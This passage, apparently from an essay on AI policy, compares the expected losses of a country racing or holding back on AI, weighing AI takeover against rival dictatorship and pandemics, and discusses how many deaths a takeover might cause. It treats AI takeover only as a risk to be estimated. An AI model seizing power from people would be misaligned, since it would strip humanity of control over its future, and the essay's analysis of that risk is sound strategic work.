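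The risk of dictatorship can easily matter more than any of this. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of gaining permanent control if the country races and a 10% chance if it holds back, and that a dictatorship would lose half the value of the human future. In the second comparison, the expected loss is now 0.135 from racing and 0.145 from holding back, so racing is better, even if takeover is three times as bad as extinction. But if a dictatorship would lose only a fifth of the future's value, and takeover and extinction are equally bad, racing loses 0.120 and holding back loses 0.115, so the country should hold back. These decisions therefore depend more on how takeover compares with rule by a rival than on how it compares with a pandemic.

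In all the examples so far, racing makes takeover more likely. If Aschenbrenner is right that having a lead makes development safer, holding back might raise the chance of takeover to 12%, because a less careful rival would build advanced AI first. Anyone who thinks takeover is especially bad would then have a stronger reason to race.

A country may not have to choose between safety and its lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, now wants developers to slow down so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States could do this and keep its lead because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. Parrack also considers what could go wrong, such as export controls failing or China pooling its computers. Countries could also share safety research, which would make takeover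 less likely whether or not anyone raced. The United States similarly shared technology for preventing unauthorised nuclear launches with the Soviet Union.

### Does the number of deaths matter?

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt remarks that moderate disagreement about deaths, such as whether to expect a takeover to kill 25% of people or 90%, probably shouldn't change people's actions much. Even if everyone survived, humanity would lose power and the future would probably be much less good.

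That is right for someone who judges by the far future, because survivors with one planet or galaxy would add almost nothing to the total. It is less convincing for someone who cares mainly about people alive today. Suppose this person leaves dictatorship aside and expects survivors to live as well as before. If a takeover would kill 90% of people and AI would prevent few pandemics, the expected share of people killed is

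racing: 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.100

holding back: 0.08 × 0.9 + 0.015 = 0.087

Holding back is better. If a takeover would kill only 25%, both figures are 0.035, so racing and holding back are equally good. If it would kill 10%, racing is slightly better.
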